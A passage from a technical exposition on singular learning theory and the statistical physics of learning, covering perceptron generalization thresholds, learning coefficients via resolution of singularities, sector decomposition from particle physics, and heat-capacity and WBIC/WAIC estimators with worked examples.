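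The annealed coefficient, 1, is thus more than 50% too high. The Gibbs error is √2 times the Bayes error because the Bayes overlap is the square root of the Gibbs overlap. Near R = 1, taking the square root halves the distance 1 − R. The error there is proportional to √(1 − R), so it falls by a factor of √2.

Buhot and colleagues also found a single perceptron that does as well as the vote, by minimising a suitable cost function. In their simulations, the variation in error from one training set to another vanished as d grew. Physicists call this property self-averaging, and it justifies using an average over datasets to describe a single dataset.

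For binary weights, Haussler and colleagues quote a replica value of α = 1.245 for the jump to perfect generalization, consistent with exhaustive computer searches for up to 32 weights. Barbier and colleagues give 1.249. Both are well below the annealed value of 1.448. Between the two thresholds, no wrong weight vector fits a typical dataset, but so many fit certain rare datasets that the expected number is still large.

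Past the jump, the data determine the teacher, but an algorithm may still fail to find it. According to *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), perfect generalization coexists with a metastable spin-glass state over an intermediate range of sample sizes. A local search can get stuck in that state, much as a supercooled liquid fails to freeze. Loureiro describes a similar "hard" phase in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that lose its sign. In this phase the data contain enough information to recover the signal, but approximate message passing, a leading fast algorithm, needs more data to succeed.

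### Least squares in both limits

Singular learning theory keeps d fixed and sends n to infinity, so α also goes to infinity. We can solve ordinary least squares exactly for any d and n, so we can use it to see how much the choice of limit matters.

Let y = w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where x has d independent Gaussian components of variance 1. Write X for the matrix whose n rows are the inputs. The least-squares estimate misses w* by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ times the noise vector. For a new input, the expected squared error in excess of the unavoidable noise is therefore the average of the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. A standard result for Gaussian matrices gives

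excess error = d/(n − d − 1), for n > d + 1.

With d fixed and n large, XᵀX approaches n times the identity matrix, and the excess error approaches d/n. This agrees with the general law λ/n for the divergence, since λ = d/2 and the divergence is half the squared error. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) also predicts that the test loss of a fixed model falls as 1/n once the sample is large. In the thermodynamic limit, the exact formula becomes 1/(α − 1). For d = 100, the exact formula and its two limits compare as follows.

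| n | Exact | Fixed d: d/n | Fixed ratio: 1/(α − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.04 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

The fixed-d approximation is about 10% too low at 1,000 examples and a factor of three too low at 150. The error comes from assuming that the data constrain every direction in parameter space about equally, not from degeneracy, since the model is regular. With 150 examples, random-matrix theory predicts eigenvalues of XᵀX/n from about 0.03 to 3.3, and the few weakly constrained directions dominate the average of the inverse eigenvalues.

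A prior tames those directions. Suppose the true weights are independent Gaussians of variance 1/d, so that signal and noise are equally strong, and the learner uses this distribution as its prior. For this model, the theorem of Barbier and colleagues reduces to two equations for the excess error e:

e = 1/(1 + r), r = α/(1 + e).

Each weight behaves as if the learner had measured it separately, with precision r in units of its prior precision. Every example adds to r, but uncertainty about the other weights acts as extra noise of variance e. Eliminating r gives e² + αe − 1 = 0. At α = 1.5, e is 0.5, a quarter of the least-squares error, and the fixed-d approximation, d/n = 0.67, is now too high. At α = 10, e is 0.099, and the approximation is accurate to about 1%.

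The free energy has the same problem. In this Gaussian model, the penalty for d parameters is roughly (d/2) log(n/d) when n is much larger than d. Watanabe's expansion splits this into (d/2) log n and a remainder that does not grow with n. For d = 100 and n = 1,000, the logarithmic term is 345 and the remainder is about −230. Because the remainder can be large when d is large, λ log n alone is a poor guide to the evidence of a large model.

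### Deeper networks, and what each limit leaves out

For decades, physicists in this tradition analyzed only simplified networks. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, classify these networks by their limitations. Networks with a few hidden units learn features of the task but can represent few functions. Extremely wide networks, in the usual scaling, can represent many functions, but their inner weights hardly change, so training only combines features that were there at the start. Deep linear networks train all their weights but compute only linear functions.

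Their own calculation avoids these restrictions. It treats networks with several nonlinear layers, each with a width proportional to the input dimension D. The number of weights and the number of examples both grow as D², so the ratio of data to parameters stays fixed, as in the perceptron. A teacher network with the same architecture and random weights generates the data.

With few examples, the best student predicts about as well as a method with fixed features. With more, its hidden units begin to align with individual units of the teacher, a change called specialisation. In a deep network this happens layer by layer, starting near the input, and deeper teachers need more data. The researchers compared the theory with Monte Carlo sampling for a two-layer network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units. The sampled network outperformed a model with fixed random features and about three times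 as many adjustable parameters. However, they had started the sampler close to the teacher, so the experiment shows how well a network could predict from the data, but not whether ordinary training would find such a network.

The theory describes only equilibrium, and in practice the specialised solution can be hard to find. An earlier study of two-layer networks by the same group, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), suggests a gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can reach. The later study finds such a gap for some teachers and not others, depending especially on whether the teacher's output weights are discrete.

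*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) extends the programme to scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls as data or parameters increase. Newcomers can learn the methods from Loureiro's tutorial or from *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala, 2026), which introduces replicas and message passing and then covers networks with fixed and learned features.

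These calculations predict entire learning curves, including the range where the numbers of examples and parameters are comparable. This is possible because they assume random inputs from a known distribution and, usually, a random teacher. They describe a typical member of a family of problems, but nobody knows the teacher or the right order parameters for a network trained on ordinary text.

Singular learning theory needs much weaker assumptions. It allows any data distribution that meets its conditions, and its λ is defined for a particular model and true distribution, or for the neighbourhood of one trained network. It can also capture differences in free energy that are lost in the thermodynamic limit. Suppose two regions of a model with a million parameters have equal loss, but their learning coefficients differ by 5. With a million examples, their free energies differ by 5 log n ≈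 69. If the bounded remainders are similar, the posterior odds are about e⁶⁹ to 1 in favour of the region with the smaller coefficient. A theory that keeps only the free energy per parameter would treat the regions as tied, because a difference of 69 is negligible when divided by a million.

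## Where algebraic geometry entered, from 1999

A difference of 5 between two learning coefficients can decide which region the posterior favours. In 1999 Watanabe proved, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, that the average free energy of a singular model grows as λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded remainder, where λ is the learning coefficient. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* credits him as the first to apply resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, to statistical learning.

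Much of the argument is ordinary statistical mechanics. Unlike a physicist's calculation, Hironaka's theorem shows that λ exists for every analytic loss and makes the sampling noise manageable near a singularity.

### From volume to free energy

Leave out the noise for now and take the population loss K as the energy. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters with K(w) < ε. Its derivative is the density of states,

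v(t) = dV/dt = ∫ δ(t − K(w)) φ(w) dw,

where δ is Dirac's delta function. Parameters with equal loss have equal Boltzmann weights, so the partition function reduces to a single integral over the loss:

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt.

This is the Laplace transform of the density of states, and for large n it depends only on small t. If V(ε) ≈ cε^λ, then v(t) ≈ cλt^(λ−1), and substituting s = nt gives

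Z(n) ≈ cΓ(λ + 1) n^(−λ).

Up to a constant factor, Z(n) is the prior volume of the parameters with loss below 1/n, so −log Z(n) is λ log n plus a constant. If V(ε) also contains a factor (log(1/ε))^(m−1), substituting ε = s/n turns that factor into (log(n/s))^(m−1), which is close to (log n)^(m−1) for large n. Taking minus its logarithm gives the term −(m − 1) log log n.

*Introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, an online tutorial, lists the volume law, the density of states and this integral among several equivalent definitions of λ. The volume law also explains why λ is at most d/2 when the prior is positive at an optimum. Near that point, K is at most some constant C times the squared distance, so the region with K < ε contains a ball of radius √(ε/C). The volume of the region therefore shrinks no faster than ε^(d/2), and degeneracy can only make it shrink more slowly.

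### Three losses by hand

The first example is K = w^(2k), with a flat prior on [−1, 1]. The loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/(2k)), so V(ε) = ε^(1/(2k)) and λ = 1/(2k). A quadratic loss has λ = 1/2, as in the Gaussian case, and a quartic loss has λ = 1/4. Physicists know the same numbers from equipartition, where the average energy is T/2 in a quadratic potential and T/4 in a quartic one.

For K = a²b² on the square [−1, 1]², the loss is below ε when |ab| < √ε. In the positive quadrant, b can take any value as long as a < √ε. For larger a it must stay below √ε/a. The area is

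√ε + ∫ (√ε/a) da = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

with the integral running from √ε to 1. The four quadrants together give 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A flat prior has density ¼ here, which changes only the constant.

The logarithm appears because the low-loss strip becomes ten times wider whenever a becomes ten times smaller. Each tenfold range of a therefore contributes the same area, and the number of such ranges grows as ε shrinks. For this prior the Laplace transform gives

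Z(n) ≈ (√π/4)(log n + 1.96)/√n.

With a million data points, −log Z is 4.96, and the two terms of Watanabe's formula add up to 4.28. Lin (2011) opened a talk, *Singular Learning Theory*, with a similar integral, (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) over the unit square, and asked whether the Gaussian formula could approximate it. It cannot, because the integral falls as log N/√N, whereas a two-dimensional Gaussian integral falls as 1/N.

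The third loss is K = (a − b)⁴ + b⁶, whose only minimum is at the origin. Power counting gives a quick estimate of V by estimating how small each variable must be for every term to stay below ε. The expanded polynomial contains a⁴ and b⁴, so both variables should be below about ε^(1/4). That gives V ~ ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2.

This answer is wrong because the quartic terms cancel along the line a = b, where only b⁶ remains. Let x = a − b. This shear leaves areas unchanged, and the loss becomes x⁴ + b⁶. Now x can be as large as ε^(1/4) and b as large as ε^(1/6), so

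V ~ ε^(1/4 + 1/6) = ε^(5/12),

and λ = 5/12. At ε = 10⁻¹² the first estimate has b confined to about 0.001, but the region actually reaches b = 0.01, as a thin sliver along the diagonal. The two values of λ cannot both be valid in their own coordinates. As *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states, λ at an interior point does not depend on the choice of analytic coordinates, provided that one includes the Jacobian with the prior.

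Measuring a and b in units of n^(−1/4) turns the exponent nK into (a − b)⁴ + n^(−1/2)b⁶. A careful physicist would notice the error, because the integral diverges along a = b if the second term is dropped. Keeping that term cuts off the integral at b ≈ n^(1/12), and this extra length changes n^(−1/2) to n^(−5/12).

Mistakes of this kind can only make the estimate of λ too high, because any low-loss region found by hand gives a lower bound on the volume and therefore an upper bound on λ. For two variables, *Stability of oscillatory integral asymptotics in two dimensions* (2011) gives the corresponding rule that power counting can overestimate λ but never underestimate it. The best coordinates, which mathematicians call adapted, give the smallest value.

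A. N. Varchenko showed that in two dimensions one can always reach adapted coordinates by subtracting a function of one variable from the other, as in x = a − b, according to *The asymptotic behavior of degenerate oscillatory integrals in two dimensions* (2008). Varchenko's proof relied on Hironaka's theorem, but Ikromov and Müller gave an elementary one in *On adapted coordinate systems* (2007), using series expansions of the curves where the function vanishes. A physicist can therefore find λ for a two-parameter model, and prove the result, without algebraic geometry. With three or more parameters this is not possible in general, because Varchenko also showed that some analytic functions have no adapted coordinates.

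### What resolution guarantees

Hironaka's theorem works for any number of parameters because it does not insist on a single change of coordinates. It provides a finite set of patches that together cover the parameter space. On each patch w = g(u), and

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian, b(u) is a positive function, and the exponents k and h are non-negative integers. The loss is now a single product, so it has no terms that could cancel, and power counting gives the right answer.

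The quickest way to do the counting is with the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

If v(t) = t^(λ−1) between 0 and 1, then ζ(z) = 1/(z + λ). A power law in the density of states thus appears as a pole of ζ at −λ. On a patch where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and b(u) = 1, the integral splits into one factor per coordinate:

ζ(z) = product over j of 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1).

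Each coordinate with k_j > 0 has a pole at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The largest of these poles, the one nearest zero, controls the volume at low loss. Hence

λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches,

and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share this value. Letting b(u) vary does not move the leading pole. Because the exponents are integers, λ is always a positive rational number. No collection of worked examples could have established that.

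The loss a²b² already has the required form, with ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)². The double pole at −1/2 gives m = 2. For x⁴ + b⁶ the theorem requires some work, and the main tool is the blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of directions through it. In practice one uses a slope, such as x/b, as a new coordinate. Three blow-ups in a row lead to a patch with x = u³v² and b = u²v, where

K = u¹²v⁶(1 + v²) and the Jacobian is u⁴v².

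The factor 1 + v² never vanishes, so it does not affect the count. The coordinate u gives (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12 and v gives (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2. The other patches produce the same two numbers, so λ is the smaller one, 5/12.

Two rules from *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* make learning coefficients easier to calculate when two losses depend on separate parameters. The coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, because the partition functions multiply. The coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. The sum rule gives 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 for x⁴ + b⁶. The product rule gives 1/2 for a²b², where both factors have coefficient 1/2 and this tie produces the logarithm.

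Watanabe's 1999 paper applies the method to a small network with two hidden units, whose output is a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx), when the true output is zero. Near the origin K behaves like

(ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)².

Power counting in the original weights requires both ab and cd to be of order √ε, which gives λ = 1. Watanabe's resolution gives λ = 2/3 and m = 1. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2.

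The region behind the 2/3 can be found by hand. In it, a is of order one, b and d are of order ε^(1/6), and c is within about ε^(1/3) of −ab/d, so the two hidden units nearly cancel. Both brackets are then of order √ε, and the volume of the region is of order ε^(1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) = ε^(2/3), so λ is at most 2/3. The resolution also rules out a larger region that the physicist might have missed.

For bigger networks, that second half is usually infeasible. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that widely applicable formulas for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activations remain largely unknown, and derives upper bounds instead. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers two-parameter models and calls explicit resolution in general notoriously difficult. Taking a value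 from the mathematical literature is also risky, since most of that literature concerns complex numbers, and *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) notes that the real and complex thresholds can differ. For K = a² + b² + c², for example, the real threshold is 3/2 and the complex one is 1.

### Noise near a singularity

With real data the energy is not K(w) but K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀), which fluctuates around K(w) from one dataset to another. If the model can represent the truth, the size of the fluctuation near an optimum is proportional to √(K/n). One can therefore write

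nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n(w) is random noise of order one. The posterior is concentrated where nK is also of order one, so the noise there is as large as the signal. Balasubramanian's razor leaves it out by design.

Defining ξ_n involves dividing by √K, which gives 0/0 at the optimum. This happens even in a regular model. Suppose each data point is a pair of measurements with unknown means a and b, both truly zero, and unit variance. Then K = ½(a² + b²), and the noise term in nK_n is √n(aξ₁ + bξ₂), where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Dividing by √(nK) leaves

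√2 (ξ₁ cos θ + ξ₂ sin θ),

where θ is the direction from the origin to (a, b). The limit at the origin depends on the direction of approach, so ξ_n has no value there. In polar coordinates the problem disappears:

nK_n = ½nr² − √n r (ξ₁ cos θ + ξ₂ sin θ).

This is smooth in r and θ because polar coordinates replace the origin with a circle of directions, which is in effect a blow-up. In a regular model one could complete the square instead, but that may not be possible at a singularity.

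Resolved coordinates work in the same way for every loss that meets Watanabe's conditions. Writing u^k for the product of the u_j^(k_j), *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* shows that

nK_n(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u).

Now ξ_n(u) is well defined everywhere, including at the optimum, and converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly Gaussian. Setting t = n u^(2k) turns the Boltzmann factor into exp(−t + √t ξ_n(u)), which no longer contains n explicitly. The density of states contributes the factor n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), as it did without noise. This gives Watanabe's expansion for the random F_n, with a remainder whose distribution converges as n grows.

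The two-weight network with a true product of zero is simple enough to check by hand. There nK_n ≈ ½n(ab)² − √n ab s, where s is approximately a standard Gaussian number that depends on the data. With a flat prior on the square, integrating over the product ab gives

F_n − nL_n(w₀) ≈ ½ log n − log log n − ½s² + 0.47.

The noise lowers the free energy by ½s², which is ½ on average, as in a regular model with one parameter.

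How much of this could a physicist get from the mean energy alone? Jensen's inequality shows that the average of F_n − nL_n(w₀) is at most −log Z(n), the free energy calculated with K. That is only an upper bound, and it concerns an average over datasets. For the lower bound, Watanabe's 1999 proof uses the largest absolute value of ξ_n(w) over all parameters, A, and shows that the average of A² stays bounded. Since A√(nK) is at most ½(nK + A²),

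nK_n ≥ ½nK − ½A².

Replacing n by n/2 in λ log n changes the term only by a constant, so the lower bound has the same leading terms as the upper bound. The matching inequality nK_n ≤ (3/2)nK + ½A² extends the argument to a single dataset. A physicist who accepts the volume law and the bound on A can therefore derive Watanabe's expansion in a few lines, though this argument shows only that the remainder is bounded.

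The expected prediction error is the difference between the average free energies at n + 1 and n data points, apart from the entropy of the true distribution. This difference is about λ/n, so an uncontrolled remainder of order one in the free energy could outweigh it. The 1999 paper therefore derives the λ/n law only by assuming that the error has an expansion of this type. Watanabe's later work removes the assumption by using the limiting noise process in resolved coordinates. This process also determines his second constant, the singular fluctuation ν, which depends on how the noise varies across the set of optimal parameters.

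Resolution of singularities does not help if the noise is too strong. Watanabe's *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (2010) calls a problem renormalizable if the mean energy near the optimum is at least a fixed multiple of the divergence between the best model distribution and its neighbours. He borrows the word from physics because rescaling such a problem leads to a universal limit. Renormalizability implies the condition on the log-likelihood ratio that his expansion requires.

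His counterexample has one parameter. The data are points in the plane, Gaussian around the origin with unit variance, and the model places the centre at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance from this centre to the origin is 1 + a⁴, so the excess loss is a⁴/2. This is already a single power of a, so it needs no resolution of singularities, and λ = 1/4. But the noise term is approximately √n aξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable. At the scale a ~ n^(−1/4), where the energy is of order one, the noise is of order n^(1/4) and dominates.

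The energy and the noise balance at a ~ n^(−1/6) instead, and the excess loss falls as n^(−2/3) rather than 1/n. Minimising na⁴/2 − √n aξ gives about −0.6 n^(1/3)|ξ|^(4/3). For a million data points and ξ = 1 this is −60, compared with 3.5 for λ log n. This happens because the model's centre moves almost along a circle around the truth. Neighbouring parameters fit nearly equally badly but describe different distributions, so random features of the dataset strongly affect which fits best, and knowing the volume exponent exactly would not help a physicist here.

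### Blow-ups in particle physics

Watanabe's insistence on algebra may surprise particle physicists, who have a routine method for untangling singular integrals. Their problem is the Feynman integral, which gives the contribution of a diagram with closed loops to a particle process. Such integrals often diverge in four dimensions. Physicists calculate them in 4 − 2η dimensions and expand in η, so that the divergences appear as poles such as 1/η. (They usually write ε for η.) After a standard change of variables, the integral has the form

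∫ (powers of the x_i) × (powers of polynomials in the x_i) dx,

with η in the exponents. The zeta function has the same form, with a single polynomial K and the exponent z.

Difficulties arise when several variables approach zero together. Sector decomposition deals with this by cutting the unit square into the triangles x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₁. In the first triangle one sets x₂ = x₁x₂′, which stretches the triangle back into a square. Bogner and Weinzierl (2008), in *Blowing up Feynman integrals*, explain that this step is a blow-up, since the origin has become an edge. One repeats it until every polynomial is a product of powers times a factor with a non-zero constant term. The remaining singular integrals are of the type

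∫ x^(p + qη) dx = 1/(p + 1 + qη),

which is also how the poles of ζ arise. A physicist who has used sector decomposition can apply it to x⁴ + b⁶ in the positive quadrant and read off 5/12.

Bogner and Weinzierl (2007), in *Resolution of singularities for multi-loop integrals*, show that an earlier algorithm by Binoth and Heinrich can run forever. For the polynomial x₁x₃² + x₂² + x₂x₃, one permitted step produces x₁ times the same polynomial with x₂ and x₃ exchanged. To prevent such loops, they use a game that Hironaka devised to illustrate the problem of resolving singularities. Player A chooses a set of variables and player B picks one of them, which changes the exponents of the polynomial by a fixed rule. A wins if the polynomial becomes a monomial times a factor with a nonzero constant term. Since the algorithm has to process every sector, A needs a strategy that wins whatever B chooses.

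Mathematicians had already found strategies that guarantee the calculation ends, and Bogner and Weinzierl built three of them into their program. The rules of the game involve no algebraic geometry, so a physicist can use the program without learning any.

There is a second limitation, and it matters more for learning theory. Bogner and Weinzierl require that the polynomials do not vanish inside the integration region. The loss ½(ab − c)² of the two-weight network vanishes along a curve through the interior. Even (a − b)⁴ + b⁶, which vanishes only at a corner of the positive quadrant, causes trouble. Substituting a = ba′ gives

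b⁴[(a′ − 1)⁴ + b²], with Jacobian b.

The procedure stops because the bracket has a constant term of 1. The exponents then give (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, which is the same wrong answer as before, because the bracket still vanishes at a′ = 1 and b = 0. This cannot happen if all the terms have the same sign.

Physicists have met this obstacle in Feynman integrals. When one scale in the integral is much smaller than the others, they add up contributions from regions identified by power counting. Jantzen, Smirnov and Smirnov (2012), in *Expansion by regions*, report that a program for finding these regions missed one where x₁ ≈ x₂, because terms of opposite sign cancel there. They split the integral at x₁ = x₂ and used the difference as a new variable, just as x = a − b fixes the third loss. They then automated the search for such changes of variable.

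A general solution is harder. *On the status of expansion by regions* (2018) states its main conjecture for polynomials with positive coefficients. *Identifying regions in wide-angle scattering via graph-theoretical approaches* (2023) still calls finding the right variables systematically an open challenge, especially for diagrams with many loops. Neural networks are usually hard cases, because weights can be positive or negative and hidden units can cancel one another. For them, sector decomposition is a good way to learn what a blow-up does, but it does not replace the general theorem.

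Some methods have moved from particle physics to statistics. *Bayesian Integrals on Toric Varieties* (2022) takes an approach first developed for Feynman integrals and uses it to compute the Bayesian evidence and to sample from posteriors.

### Watanabe's case to physicists

In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, Watanabe (2024) makes his own case for algebra to theoretical physicists interested in AI. The article appeared in *Reviews in Mathematical Physics* in 2025 and is first on the reading list of *Singular learning theory and statistical inference*, a study project supervised by Calin Lazaroiu. Watanabe dedicates it to Huzihiro Araki, who brought operator algebras into statistical mechanics and quantum field theory. The dedication implies that physics has needed abstract algebra before.

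He starts with a table similar to LaMont and Wiggins's. He thinks the two subjects are so alike in formal structure that a mathematician need not distinguish them. They differ in how researchers use a model. A physicist chooses an energy function (a Hamiltonian), computes the average free energy and compares the predictions with experiment. Even a Hamiltonian that is wrong in detail can give the right large-scale behaviour, because of universality. A statistician assumes that every model is wrong and asks which one suits the amount of data available.

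Watanabe argues for algebra after this table, on the grounds that a singular energy is not a perturbation of a quadratic one. His conclusion that algebra is necessary is fair for arbitrary singular models but too strong for individual ones, as the hand calculations for a²b² and (a − b)⁴ + b⁶ show. He also mentions a second way to establish the poles of the zeta function, through a differential equation for powers of K that leads to the Bernstein–Sato polynomial. This method avoids Hironaka's theorem but is no less algebraic.

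Watanabe rejects the idea of avoiding singularities by treating parameters with the same predictions as one point, much as physicists remove redundant descriptions in a gauge theory. If the original point is a singularity, its neighbourhood in the reduced space generally has infinite dimension, so the reduced space is no easier to understand. He connects this to AI alignment, because if a weight has no unique role, inspecting the weights cannot show whether a network has learned what its designer intended.

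The thermodynamic limit exists for homogeneous models, such as one whose output is the inner product of the weights and the input, but he thinks it may not exist for layered networks with complicated singularities. He leaves the study of large inhomogeneous models without this limit for future work.

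## Heat capacity as a count of effective parameters, from 2017

Researchers cannot calculate λ for a large trained network by resolving singularities, so they have to measure it as a heat capacity. Physicists use heat capacity to count the active degrees of freedom in a gas or a crystal, and in 2017 LaMont and Wiggins proposed counting the effective parameters of a statistical model in the same way.

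### Equipartition for quadratic and singular losses

Let E(w) = nL_n(w) be the total energy. The first derivative of log Z_n(β) with respect to β is minus the average energy, and the second derivative is the variance of the energy. In terms of the temperature T = 1/β,

heat capacity = d⟨E⟩/dT = β² Var(E),

where angle brackets denote an average over the tempered posterior. One can therefore measure a heat capacity by changing the temperature slightly, or by recording how much the energy fluctuates at a fixed temperature.

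Suppose the loss is quadratic, with curvatures h₁, …, h_d along its axes, and the prior is flat wherever the posterior has appreciable mass. Then

βE = βE_min + ½nβ(h₁u₁² + … + h_d u_d²).

Under the Gibbs distribution, each term ½nβh_j u_j² is half the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so it has mean ½ and variance ½. The terms are independent, so the excess of βE over its minimum has mean d/2 and variance d/2, and the heat capacity is d/2. A direction with no curvature adds nothing to these totals. For the other directions, the curvatures cancel because the parameters move less along a stiff direction, but the same movement raises the energy more.

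For a singular loss, leave out the noise again and let E = nK. The volume law makes the density of states proportional to t^(λ−1) at low loss t. Multiplying by the Boltzmann weight exp(−nβt) and setting s = nβt gives

density of s = s^(λ−1) e^(−s)/Γ(λ).

This is the Gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean and variance both equal λ. The heat capacity is therefore λ at any temperature low enough for the power law to hold. The quadratic loss is the special case λ = d/2. Watanabe's network with two tanh units has four weights, but its heat capacity is 2/3 when the true output is zero.

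If the multiplicity m is greater than 1, the logarithm in the volume law lowers the mean of nβK to about λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ). For K = a²b² on the square, with a million data points and β = 1/log n, the partition function from the previous section gives about 0.42 for both the mean and the heat capacity. Both approach 0.5 as n grows, but the correction shrinks only as 1/log(nβ).

### Measuring λ by sampling

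Integrating the average energy over β recovers the free energy:

F_n = ∫ ⟨nL_n⟩_β dβ, from β = 0 to β = 1.

*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) explains that there must then be one intermediate temperature at which the average energy equals the free energy. Without noise, the Gamma distribution gives an average energy of nL_n(w₀) + λ/β. The free energy is nL_n(w₀) + λ log n to leading order, so the two agree at β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved in 2012 that the exact β at which they agree, multiplied by log n, converges to 1 even for singular models with noisy data. His widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average of nL_n at β = 1/log n, so it requires sampling at only one temperature instead of many.

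Solving for λ gives the sampling estimator from the first section,

λ̂ = nβ(⟨L_n(w)⟩ − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where the reference parameter w* is in practice the trained network.

The high temperature reduces the effect of noise in the data. In the earlier Gaussian mean example, with a flat prior, the correct value is ½. If the true mean is the reference, the estimator averages ½ − β/2, which is 0 at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 1/log n with a million data points. If the sample mean is the reference, the estimate is ½ at every temperature, because the sample mean minimizes the training loss. A trained network may be at neither point. If its total energy nL_n(w*) is off by δ, the estimate of λ is off by βδ, so the choice of reference matters less when β is small.

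Some error remains even with perfect sampling. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, give the random error of WBIC as order √(log n). The error of λ̂ is then 1/√(log n) multiplied by a constant that depends on the model. The factor 1/√(log n) falls only from 0.33 to 0.27 as the dataset grows from ten thousand to a million points.

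Hayashi and colleagues also use the Imai estimator, which is the heat capacity, β² times the variance of nL_n, at β = 1/log n. It converges to λ with an error of the same order. It needs no reference point but requires more samples. For a Gamma distribution with λ = 100, a thousand independent samples determine the mean to about 0.3% and the variance only to about 4.5%.

### Two constants and four errors

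In the Gaussian example, with the true mean as the reference, noise completely cancels the thermal energy at β = 1. This is the temperature of ordinary Bayesian inference, and λ alone does not determine the errors there.

Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, distinguishes four errors. Bayes prediction averages the model's probabilities over the posterior, while Gibbs prediction uses a single parameter drawn from it. One can test either kind of prediction on new data or on the training data. In each case the error is the average log loss minus that of the true distribution. For large n, the expected errors depend only on λ, β and the singular fluctuation ν:

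| Error, multiplied by n | Any β | β = 1 | Gaussian mean, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, new data | (λ − ν)/β + ν | λ | 1/2 |
| Bayes, training data | (λ − ν)/β − ν | λ − 2ν | −1/2 |
| Gibbs, new data | λ/β + ν | λ + ν | 1 |
| Gibbs, training data | λ/β − ν | λ − ν | 0 |

A physicist can derive all four from the rescaled posterior that resolution of singularities provides. Near the optimum, t = nK has a density proportional to

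t^(λ−1) exp(−βt + β√t ξ),

where ξ is the noise from the data. The integral over t of the derivative of t^λ exp(−βt + β√t ξ) is zero, because the function vanishes at both ends. Writing the derivative out gives

2⟨t⟩ − ⟨√t ξ⟩ = 2λ/β.

Physicists prove the virial theorem with the same trick. Here ⟨t⟩ is n times the Gibbs error on new data, and ⟨t − √t ξ⟩ is n times the Gibbs error on the training data. These two quantities therefore sum to 2λ/β, and in the limit this holds for each dataset separately.

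The difference between the two Gibbs errors is ⟨√t ξ⟩, whose average over datasets is 2ν. In the Gaussian example √t ξ = sy, where y is the parameter in units of 1/√n and s is a standard Gaussian number set by the data. The noise s acts on y like an external field. For Gaussian s, the average of s⟨y⟩ equals the average of the response d⟨y⟩/ds, and this response is β Var(y). The general result has the same form. Let

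V_n(β) = the sum over data points of the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w).

Then the average of βV_n(β) tends to 2ν(β). A model overfits to the extent that its posterior can still respond to noise in individual data points.

Averaging probabilities before taking the logarithm lowers the loss by half the variance of the log-likelihood. Each Bayes error is therefore smaller than the corresponding Gibbs error by V_n/(2n), or ν/(nβ), which completes the table. For the Gaussian mean, the Gibbs error on new data reproduces the two terms from the first section. The 1/n term comes from ν and the 1/(nβ) term from λ, and both are halved because the divergence is half the squared error.

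In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2 at every temperature. In singular models they generally differ, and ν can depend on β. They can also differ in a regular model that does not contain the truth. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) derives the same formulas for that case, with λ = d/2 and a separate ν. For example, if the data have variance 4 but the model assumes variance 1 and learns only the mean, λ is still ½, while V_n tends to 4 and ν is 2.

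The table also gives an estimate of prediction error without test data. On average, the Bayes loss on new data exceeds the Bayes training loss by 2ν/n, and βV_n/n estimates this gap. Adding it to the training loss gives Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, WAIC. Watanabe tested an early version on reduced-rank regression, a linear network with a narrow middle layer, using six inputs, six outputs, a true rank of 3 and 500 data points. With six hidden units the network has 72 weights, but its λ is only 17, so the predicted error is 17/500 = 0.034. Over 25 simulated datasets, the measured error averaged 0.035 and WAIC's estimate averaged 0.031. Both varied by almost 0.01 between datasets.

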